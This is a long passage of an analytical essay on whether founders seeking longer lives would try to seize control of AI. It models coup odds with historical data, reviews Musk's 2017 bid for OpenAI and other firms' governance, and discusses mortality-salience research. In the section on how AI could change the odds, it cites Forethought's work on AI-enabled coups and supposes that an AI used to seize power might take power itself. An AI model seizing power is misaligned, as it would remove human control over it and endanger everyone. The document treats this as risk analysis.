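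Control of AI also becomes less useful as insurance when many founders seek it, because each one gives the others more reason to fear him and to seek control first. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that if AI gave two actors stronger reasons to harm each other, the general advice would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which neither would want everyone to follow. They also warn that developers racing to be first may spend less on safety and accept fewer delays for testing. A founder who joined the race to protect his own life might therefore raise the risk that AI kills him and everyone else.

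Governments reason the same way, though not out of a wish to live longer. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". A founder could hold the same view about a rival company because he feared for his money, his country or his freedom. Racing to stay ahead is therefore weak evidence that he wants a longer life.

A founder could take a middle course and run one of several leading AI companies without trying to control the others. He would then have capable AI of his own if a rival cut him off, and his company would help to stop any rival from gaining a monopoly. This is the best argument that a wish for longer life supports some control of AI. It also gives him a selfish reason to want his competitors to survive. But it works only while the companies stay roughly equal, and each of them will be tempted to pull ahead.

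A founder who does not own an AI company can also help keep power divided. He could support treaties, laws against secret loyalties in AI systems, and outside audits that would reveal an attempt to take over. He could also pay to publish the recipe for any treatment he funds and to build factories in several countries. How long he needed this protection would depend on the treatment. If one course lasted for life, a rival who later took power could still kill him but could not take the treatment back. If he needed a new dose every ten years, he would have to worry for the rest of his life about who controlled the supply.

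## Would trying to seize control put the longer life at risk?

The comparison between competing for control and keeping power divided left out the danger of competing. A founder who only buys shares faces little danger, but one who tries to seize power and fails may die or spend the rest of his life in prison.

### The break-even chance of success

Four probabilities determine whether an attempt would improve a founder's chance of getting a treatment for ageing:

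- *m* is his chance of getting it if he never tries to seize power.
- *s* is his chance of getting it if he tries and succeeds.
- *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- *d* is the chance that a failed attempt ends in his death or imprisonment.

Suppose the founder cares only about getting the treatment, leaving aside the fairly short life he would have without it. His chance of getting it is *m* if he doesn't try to seize control and *s* if he tries and succeeds. If he fails but stays alive and free, his chance is still *m*, and if he ends up dead or imprisoned, it is zero. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the probability that a failed attempt leaves him dead or imprisoned. An attempt improves his chance only if *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*m* is greater than *m*, which means that *p* must exceed *dm* / (*s* − (1 − *d*)*m*).

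When *s* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, a founder who already has an 80 percent chance of treatment needs *p* to be above 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, because success would raise his chance of treatment by 10 percentage points and failure would lower it by 40 on average. If he has only a 30 percent chance, *p* must be above 0.15/0.75, or 20 percent, because success would raise his chance by 60 points and failure would lower it by an average of 15.

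So the answer depends mostly on whether he trusts other people to let him buy the treatment. With even odds of success, he should try only if *m* is below 60 percent. If *m* is as high as *s*, he should not try even if he is certain to win. The model includes only his own interests, and most people would reject a coup because of what it does to everybody else.

### Does expecting centuries make a person more careful?

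The length of the treated life does not appear in the formula, because a longer life raises what someone could gain from success and lose through failure in the same proportion. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect someone who could live for a thousand years to take fewer risks than someone who could live to ninety.

If we include the years a person would live without treatment, a longer treated life makes trying to seize control slightly more attractive. The 62-year-old man in the earlier tables can expect 22 more years without treatment, and we assume that prison would be as bad for him as death.

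| Years the treatment adds | Break-even *p* if *m* = 0.8 | Break-even *p* if *m* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 46% |
| 1,400 | 80% | 21% |

He has his 22 remaining years even without the treatment, and trying to seize control puts them at risk however many years the treatment would add. Those 22 years matter a lot compared with a gain of thirty years, but very little compared with a gain of 1,400. If he discounts the far future, his case is closer to the first row.

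The prospect of a longer life therefore deters a founder from trying to seize control only if he expects to get that life anyway. It deters him most after he has had a lasting treatment, because *m* is then 1. If he thinks his rivals will keep the treatment from him, he has no such reason for caution, and the prospect of a longer life gives him more to gain by fighting them.

### How often coups succeed

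The best evidence about *p* comes from ordinary coups. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as having failed.

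Someone who is only starting to plot a coup probably has a chance of success below one half. Powell and Thyne left out plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, includes them. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them, and no database can count plots that nobody discovered.

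Leaders who already hold office succeed much more often. In a self-coup, a president or prime minister breaks the law to get more power or to stay in office, for example by sending troops to close parliament. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, say that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed. They had recorded 46 such attempts since 1945.

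None of these figures fits the head of an AI company well. He is not part of the state, so Powell and Thyne would not count his attempt as a coup unless he had allies in government. He does not command troops either, and *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) found that civilians led only a few of the 474 coups it studied. Only 12 of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe, and a third of those succeeded. A founder in California may not have the same chance as a general in a country where the army has already overthrown several governments.

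### What happens to people who fail

The closest large body of evidence for *d* concerns rulers who lost office. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) covers 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left office under their country's normal rules, 8 percent suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 80 percent of those who lost power irregularly, usually by force.

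*Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) gives counts for a longer period, 1875 to 2004. Of 567 rulers whose own countrymen removed them irregularly, 110 escaped punishment, 241 went into exile, 102 went to prison and 114 lost their lives. Death and prison together make up 38 percent. Using that figure for *d* lowers the break-even chance of success from 80 to 75 percent when *m* is 0.8, and from 20 to 16 percent when *m* is 0.3.

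This calculation treats exile as harmless, which would be true if the founder escaped with his fortune to a country that sold the treatment. If governments froze his money and no clinic would take him, exile would be nearly as bad for his lifespan as prison. Counting exile as a loss raises *d* to 81 percent and the two thresholds to 87 and 29 percent.

Deposed rulers also differ from failed plotters, who may well fare worse. A new government may be content to let the old ruler leave the country, but a ruler who has just survived a coup attempt wants to deter others. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, hypothesise that such rulers purge known and potential rivals, and that those who purge more severely stay in power longer.

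In a democracy, a failed plotter is more likely to be tried in court than shot. Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got past armed soldiers and police and voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He has appealed, but the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in July (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeal court cut his sentence to 23 years in another case, for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). His former defence minister received 23 years in the same case, and sentences like that make it harder for future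 plotters to find helpers.

Failed attempts do not always end this way. Chin and Wright also class Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election as an attempted self-coup, a label his supporters reject. He was not imprisoned and later won a second term. But he had a large party and millions of voters behind him, and a founder probably would not.

If the treatment were cheap, prisons might provide it along with other medicine, and someone serving a life sentence could then spend several centuries in prison. This counts as a loss in the model, and most founders would presumably see it as one too.

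### How AI could change the odds

Chin and Wright say that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites defect. Yoon, for example, declared martial law without first securing the support of his party's leaders, and 18 of the party's members joined the vote against it. AI that obeyed one person could remove this obstacle. In their report on coups for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI better than top human experts at skills such as strategic planning would make a coup possible even in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to attempt one are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

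If they are right, the historical rate of about one half is a poor guide to the chances of a founder with such AI. Suppose it raised his chance of success to 85 percent. That is above the 80 percent he needs when *m* is 0.8, so even a founder who mostly trusted the market would have a selfish reason to try. This is the most worrying result in the model, but it assumes that nobody else has comparable AI. Governments and rival companies could use theirs to detect the plot or resist it, which is another reason the danger depends so much on exclusive access.

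The founder would also have to trust his AI not to take power for itself. A commenter on Forethought's report pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep that AI in check. If there is a 5 percent chance that the AI takes over and the founder dies, *s* falls from 0.9 to about 0.86 and the break-even chance of success rises from 80 to 88 percent, so his 85 percent chance is no longer enough. If the risk is 20 percent, *s* falls to 0.72, which is lower than the 0.8 he would have had by doing nothing, so he should not try at all.

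### The dangers of ruling

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for a week. A founder who wants to live for centuries would have to hold it much longer, and taking power by force makes that harder. Goemans and colleagues found that rulers who came to power irregularly were over three times as likely as others to lose it irregularly. For regimes that are partly democratic and partly authoritarian, Goemans estimated that a ruler who entered irregularly and stayed at peace had a 33 percent chance of irregular removal within five years, compared with 23 percent for one who entered by the rules.

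A 33 percent chance of losing power over five years is about 7.7 percent a year. If the treatment were fifteen years away and the annual risk stayed constant, a founder who seized power would have a 70 percent chance of losing power before the treatment arrived. If 38 percent of those who lost power died or went to prison, he would have about a 27 percent chance of missing the treatment for that reason. His *s* would drop from 0.9 to about 0.66, even if he did as well in exile as in power. At that level, a founder with *m* = 0.8 would be better off if his coup failed than if it succeeded, provided he could walk away from the failure.

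The danger would matter even more if treatment stopped a ruler from ageing. About a fifth of irregularly removed rulers died, so a yearly removal risk of 7.7 percent means a 1.5 percent chance of a violent death each year. Adding that to Bostrom's 0.07 percent yearly risk of death for people who do not age would cut life expectancy from about 1,430 years to 62. This overstates the danger, because Goemans and colleagues' preliminary analyses suggest that the effect of taking power irregularly fades with time. But even a tenth of that risk would cut life expectancy to about 440 years, so someone who wanted to live to the year 3000 would have a better chance outside high office.

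AI might make a ruler much safer. Forethought notes that even dictators today rely on other people to keep power, and those people can overthrow them. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials would have less to fear from his generals, though he would depend on the AI for the rest of a very long life.

### People with little to lose

An old or sick founder may have a low *m* even if everyone will be free to buy the treatment, because he may die before it goes on sale. The table assumes that it will go on sale in fifteen years, that a ruler could bring that forward to ten, and that anyone still alive when it goes on sale will get it. Five years is a generous estimate of the time a ruler could save, since power does little to speed up clinical trials. The table also uses the earlier mortality figures and keeps *d* at 0.5.

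| | Age 41 | Age 62 | Age 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living 15 years (*m*) | 95% | 73% | 18% |
| Chance of living 10 years (*s*) | 97% | 85% | 41% |
| Break-even chance of success (*p*) | 95% | 76% | 27% |

The man of 82 could rationally accept odds that would be absurd for the man of 41. The political scientist Goemans makes a similar argument about rulers: those who expect a coup may gamble on a war, because defeat can hardly make their punishment worse. He gives the same explanation for why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing.

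A founder with two years to live would lose little by trying to seize control and failing, but he would gain no extra years by succeeding unless a treatment arrived within those two years. He would do better to spend them trying experimental drugs, which he can do without seizing control.

People can also seek power that is dangerous to hold because they are unsafe without it. Goemans and colleagues ask why anyone would want to be president of Haiti, where 64 percent of past leaders were punished after leaving office. One answer they give is that whoever holds power may persecute a contender who stays out of it. A founder of any age could reason the same way if he expected a hostile rival to rule.

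### Misjudging the odds

The model gives the right answer only if the founder's estimates are right. Yoon presumably thought he would succeed, and the record of earlier self-coups might have encouraged him. He misjudged his own allies, and statistics on other countries could not have corrected that mistake.

The people who act are also more likely than others to have overestimated their chances. Ten founders might each have a 50 percent chance of success and be willing to act only if they thought it was above 80 percent. If their guesses varied, most would do nothing, and any who acted would have badly overestimated their chances. Founders who have built huge companies against long odds may be especially likely to make this mistake.

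Misjudging *m* is just as dangerous. If a founder's true chance of buying the treatment is 80 percent but he thinks it is 30 percent, he will be willing to attempt a coup that has a 25 percent chance of success. In the model, the attempt would lower his real chance of treatment from 80 percent to about 53 percent. Evidence that he will be able to buy the treatment therefore makes him less dangerous if he believes it.

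### Taking power slowly

The model fits a coup, which either succeeds or fails, much better than a slow accumulation of power. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) similarly separates 147 rapid, illegal self-coups from takeovers that incumbents carry out gradually. A founder could build power slowly by winning government contracts, buying up rivals and making officials dependent on his systems. If one step failed, he would lose some money or a lawsuit and could try something else.

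In the formula, this means *d* is very small. If a failed attempt had only a 2 percent chance of ending in death or prison, a founder with *m* = 0.8 would need just a 14 percent chance of success, so the fear of losing a long life would hardly restrain him.

Ten steps that each carried a 2 percent chance of disaster would together carry an 18 percent chance, though a founder could stop after any of them. Each step might also alarm his rivals and the government, so later steps would probably be more dangerous than the first. In 2017 Evo Morales, then president of Bolivia, persuaded the courts to let him run again despite term limits. Chin and Wright do not count this as a self-coup because the procedure was constitutional. Two years later, after a disputed election, Morales lost the army's support and fled to Mexico.

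Many of the early steps toward control are also ordinary business, and a founder would take them for profit whether or not he wanted to live to 150. He may never face a single decision where he must weigh extra years of life against the risk of prison. By the time he has enough power to exclude everyone else, he may think giving it up is more dangerous than keeping it.

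## Have founders who want longer lives sought more control of AI?

If wanting a longer life leads founders to seek control of AI, the founders who most want to live longer should have sought the most control, and at least some should have given longer life as a reason. Public statements are a poor guide to motives, but lawsuits sometimes provide better evidence because lawyers can force people to hand over emails and diaries they never meant to publish. The dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI has produced a lot of this evidence.

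### Musk's bid for OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was its largest donor. By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they began planning a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails and messages that followed. Musk wanted to own 50 to 60 percent of the shares and be chief executive. Altman later testified that Musk had first asked for 90 percent, according to CTV News.

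In an email of 13 September 2017, Musk planned to appoint four directors to the board and have the common shareholders elect three more. In practice, those three seats would belong to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. With four of the seven seats, he wrote, he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". If the board grew to sixteen, he would appoint only a quarter of it, and he called a quarter his minimum comfort level.

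The email also included a rule that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's four appointees could therefore have prevented this dilution and kept their majority by blocking every new member. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control later.

A week after the email, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but also that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes.

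The participants have given several explanations for why he wanted control:

- **Mars.** Brockman testified that Musk said he needed $80 billion to build a city there, as Cyprus Mail (2026) reports.
- **Experience.** Musk said he had been burned in the past by not having full control, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).
- **Temperament.** Altman testified that Musk was unwilling to trust others with important decisions and had made it a rule to work only on ventures he controlled, Quartz (2026) reports.
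- **Money.** Musk told the court that he was providing almost all the funding, so "initial control would make sense". He denied wanting total control indefinitely, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026).

Musk also testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be a nonprofit because he worried about safety and did not want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling AI (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

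OpenAI is not a neutral source, because it published the emails while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late (Fortune, 2026), so it never decided whose account of 2017 was true. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote their objections more than six years before Musk sued, and he doesn't deny that he asked for initial control.

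Neither side gave longer life as a reason. The closest anyone came to the subject was when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman testified that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The founders assumed he would die, so his answer does not prove that he had no hope of avoiding death. But if he had wanted control of AI so that he could live for centuries, he would probably have thought about how long he meant to keep it.

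Musk's spending doesn't suggest that he saw OpenAI as a way to save his own life either. He gave it about $38 million, although OpenAI had said at its launch that he might eventually give as much as $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla thinks Musk broke this commitment because he wanted control. In a private note from November 2017, Brockman wrote that Musk was "not going to give up on mars" to fund OpenAI. He wondered why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything.

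The emails, diaries and testimony don't mention longer life as one of Musk's main reasons. Suppose we began with a 10 percent suspicion that it was, and thought that if so, there was an even chance these records would have revealed it. Finding nothing should then lower our suspicion to about 5 percent. OpenAI's lawyers had every reason to use such a motive against him if they had found it. OpenAI has since accused him of jealousy and of regretting that he left, but not of seeking a longer life.

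Musk made the best-documented attempt by any founder to control a frontier AI developer, even though he opposed very long lives. A founder can therefore badly want control of AI without wanting to live much longer. Wanting a longer life could still lead other founders to seek that control.

### Altman's job

Altman is a better test because his interest in ageing began around 2015, two years before these negotiations. He was the only other candidate for chief executive. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they did not understand why the title mattered so much to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

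Altman could still have had a motive that he had not disclosed. But when two colleagues who worked closely with him tried to guess what it was, they thought of politics, not longevity. Musk's lawyers later spent much of the trial attacking Altman's honesty. They could have brought up his deposit for preserving his brain, which had been public since 2018, but press accounts of the cross-examination do not mention it.

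In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI's board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him that November. Former directors testified that one reason was his "resistance to board oversight". He returned within five days, after employees protested. In his own testimony, he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said he had put years of his life into the company and saw that it was about to be destroyed. Most founders would probably feel the same about a company that had nothing to do with AI.

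Altman has less formal control of his company than several other founders have of theirs. He testified in May 2026 that his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one through Y Combinator. A nonprofit foundation controls the company. Someone who planned to depend on OpenAI for the next fifty years would have good reason to want a controlling share of the votes. But owning so little may have helped colleagues and politicians trust him.

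Altman has also argued for sharing AI. He testified that the founders created OpenAI partly because they believed no single person should control AGI. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. These views suit his company's business, since it sells AI to more than a billion people. But those sales also deploy AI broadly, which a founder hoping to buy a life-extending treatment should want.

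### Votes at Google and Meta

Larry Page and Sergey Brin have much firmer control. Before Google went public in 2004, they gave themselves shares with ten votes each, and together they still hold about half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. They told investors that this would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence Google, and would let it pursue long-term projects. Google founded Calico in 2013 and bought DeepMind in 2014, so they can't have designed these shares to control AI in order to live longer. They may have found new reasons to keep the shares, but neither has named longer life as one.

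Page and Brin both stopped running Alphabet in December 2019. Brin's departure is some evidence against a link between wanting a longer life and seeking control of AI, because he had known for more than a decade that he had a high risk of Parkinson's disease. He later returned to work on Google's AI models, and has said that the technology was too exciting to miss and that retirement had made him feel less sharp.

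Hassabis gave up ownership of his company, DeepMind, when he sold it to Google in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking Google for more independence, without success. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the leaders thought a single company should not control powerful AI.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares. He told employees in 2019 that without this control he would have lost his job several times, for example when he refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo in 2006. Facebook was then a social network for students, and controlling it had no bearing on his lifespan.

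Control and medicine were connected in his case, but he was trying to stop his medical giving from weakening his control, not seeking control to advance medicine. In December 2015 Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares, partly to fund research on disease. This would eventually have cost him his majority of the votes, so in 2016 Facebook proposed a new class of shares without votes, which he could sell or donate while keeping control. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in 2017, saying that the share price had risen enough for him to fund his giving and keep control without it. He justified keeping control to shareholders by saying that he wanted to keep building for the long term, not by saying that it would lead to better medicine.

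### Anthropic's trust

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic but has accepted a formal limit on his power. In 2023 the company announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and would gain the right to elect most of its board. The trust's stated purpose was to weigh the public interest against that of the shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders can still change the trust without the trustees' consent.

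That same year, OpenAI's directors reportedly asked Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. His refusal is some evidence that he wasn't seeking as much control of AI as possible, although he may just have judged that OpenAI's staff would never accept him.

In the essay that predicts lifespans of 150 years, Amodei argues for a kind of exclusive control. He wants a coalition of democracies to get a clear lead in AI, partly by denying advanced chips to its adversaries, and then to offer other countries a share in the benefits if they cooperate. The essay links longer life and control more closely than anything else an AI leader has written. But he wants the lead so that democracies can defeat or deter autocracies, and better medicine is one of the rewards for joining the coalition. He doesn't argue that control is needed to produce the medicine.

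He also doesn't ask for this power himself. When a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he said that no one had and that he was deeply uncomfortable with it. But he has used the control he does have. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It cited civil liberties and the technology's unreliability.

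### Thiel and Bezos

Peter Thiel objects to death more openly than any of the others, but he has not sought more control of AI than they have. His venture firm has instead taken small stakes in several rivals, investing in DeepMind before Google bought it and later in OpenAI and Anthropic. He has special voting shares in Palantir, but it mostly builds software around other developers' models. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he presented AI mainly as a way out of technological stagnation. Someone who expected to buy a life-extending treatment, but did not know which company would help find it, might well spread investments across rivals.

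Jeff Bezos took a larger role in AI in 2025, when he became joint chief executive of Project Prometheus, a start-up with $6.2 billion in funding. It is developing AI for engineering and manufacturing products such as cars and spacecraft. His co-chief executive, Vik Bajaj, helped found Google's life-sciences company, so the two could have chosen to work on ageing if that had been their aim. Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic but doesn't control it.

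| Person | Unusually strong wish for a longer life? | Control of a frontier AI developer | Main reasons given for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Probably | Runs OpenAI, no direct stake | Protecting what he built |
| Thiel | Probably | None, minority stakes | None |
| Musk | No | Controls xAI | Mars, his funding, past experience |
| Zuckerberg | No sign | Most of Meta's votes | Building for the long term |
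| Page and Brin | No sign | About half of Alphabet's votes | Freedom from outside pressure |
| Amodei | No sign | Runs Anthropic, with a trust over the board | Safety, public benefit |
| Hassabis | No sign | Runs a division of Alphabet | Keeping AI from a single company |
| Bezos | Unclear | None, runs a smaller AI company | None |
| Ellison | Unclear | None, Oracle rents out computing | None |

None of these founders has given living longer as a reason for seeking control of AI. The men with the firmest control do not seem to be the ones who most want to live longer.

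### Ten famous men

The way we chose the people in the table could by itself make founders who want longer lives look less likely to control AI. We included each person because he leads an AI company, or because he is known for his interest in ageing, or both.

Suppose that, of 1,000 rich founders, 50 control an AI company and 100 fund research on ageing. If the two are unrelated, about five founders will do both. A journalist who lists everyone who does at least one will have 145 names. On that list, only 5 percent of the founders who fund ageing research control an AI company, but all 45 of the others do, because that is the only other way to get on the list. The journalist would see a strong negative relationship that does not exist among founders in general.

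A correlation between wanting a longer life and controlling an AI company would not have settled the question either. Suppose five of the ten founders were keen to live longer, and four of those five controlled an AI company, compared with one of the other five. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in ten. The ten cases are also not independent. Page and Brin share a company, Musk and Altman founded one together, and Thiel has known several of the others for decades.

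Even if a much larger group showed a reliable link between wanting a longer life and seeking control of AI, something else might explain it. Someone who thinks technology can solve almost any problem may invest in both AI and ageing research without wanting one for the sake of the other. Following several hundred founders for many years would be more informative, because it could show whether they sought more control after a serious diagnosis or the death of a parent. Brin's genetic test was a similar event, and he stepped back from running Google eleven years after he wrote about it, but this is only one case.

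### Reminders of death

Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can choose at random who thinks about death. In *Power and Death*, Belmi and Pfeffer (2016) tested whether thinking about death makes people want power. They started from terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by defending their culture's values and thinking well of themselves.

In several of the six experiments described in Zimmerman (2016), some participants wrote about what would happen to their bodies when they died, and others wrote about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. They then rated ten statements such as "I would like to be in a powerful position in an organization". Men who had written about death expressed more interest in power than men who had written about dental pain, but women showed no such difference. In two follow-up experiments, men reminded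 of death reported behaving more dominantly over the next week, but both sexes also reported being more helpful to others.

The other experiments tested whether feeling powerful makes death less frightening. In one, participants played either chief executives, who read confidential salary documents, or subordinates, who typed memos. Everyone then watched a weather report and a film of an autopsy. The autopsy made all of them more anxious, especially the subordinates.

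If these results are right, they suggest a different motive from the one tested here. A founder might want power because it calms his fear of death, even if it won't lengthen his life. He wouldn't need to know anything about ageing research, and learning that he could buy the same treatment as a customer wouldn't make him want power less. This could apply to Musk as easily as to Altman. It would also apply to any kind of power, so it wouldn't explain why someone wanted to control AI in particular.

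Reminders of death may have little or no effect on people, though. *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites a well-known analysis of 277 experiments on such reminders, most of which measured things other than a wish for power. The average correlation was 0.35, which means that a random person reminded of death would score higher than a random person in the comparison group about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A more recent analysis found an effect about half as large, which lowers the figure to 60 percent.

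In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) ran a much larger test of one of the theory's classic findings. In the original experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,200 people. Experts on the theory, including some of the original researchers, advised about half of the laboratories, in case the effect depended on details that outsiders would miss. Neither the advised laboratories nor the others found the effect.

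The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. This means a person reminded of death would score higher than one who was not about 52 percent of the time. Defenders of the theory replied that Klein and colleagues had broken their own plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect reappeared without those laboratories. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then repeated the analysis under every reasonable combination of rules for whom to include, and most versions gave evidence against the effect. Treger and colleagues also failed to find such effects in five experiments of their own, which they had not designed as exact replications.

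None of these replications measured the wish for power, so they don't refute Belmi and Pfeffer, but they make that result less believable because it depends on the same method. The method does seem to make people think about death, which Rife et al. (2025) confirmed with 3,447 people in 11 countries. It is doubtful whether thinking about death then changes what they want.

Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence about founders. Agreeing more strongly with a statement about leadership a few minutes after writing an essay about death is very different from spending ten years trying to control an AI company. If one such essay could lead to that, we would expect hospital doctors and undertakers, who deal with death at work, to seek power unusually often.

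### Does power make people want more years?

Being powerful might also lead people to want longer lives. Powerful people have more to lose by dying than most, and they cannot pass on everything they enjoy about their position.

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone picked up a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter said that people could keep receiving new organs, grow younger as they aged and perhaps become immortal. Xi replied that some people predict humans may live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to journalists that they had discussed the subject.

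By then both men had held power for a long time and had made it easier to stay. Putin became president at 47, and Xi became China's leader at 59. China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Putin could remain in office until 2036, when he will be 83. No record from the time shows that a wish for longer life influenced those decisions. The conversation in Beijing is good evidence that the subject interests them, but two men in their seventies might have had the same conversation if neither held power.

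Several founders gained power before they backed research on ageing. Page and Brin secured voting control of Google before it founded Calico, and Bezos had run Amazon for more than 25 years before Altos existed. But this is weak evidence that power created the wish for a longer life, because a founder has to get rich before he can pay for laboratories, and he may have had the wish since he was a student. Altman is an exception, since he was curious about ageing by the time he helped to found OpenAI.

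Belmi and Pfeffer's experiments give a reason to doubt that power makes people want longer lives. If feeling powerful reduces the fear of death, powerful people might worry less about dying. They could still want to live longer because they enjoy their lives so much, but that reason would apply to other happy people too.

If power does make people want longer lives, the greater danger is that those who already control AI will be slower to give it up, rather than that founders who want longer lives will try to take control of it. A ruler or founder who expects to stay healthy until 120 has less reason to choose a successor at 75. Putin's interest in AI came before his interest in living longer. In September 2017, when Musk was negotiating for control of OpenAI, Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, without mentioning his own lifespan.
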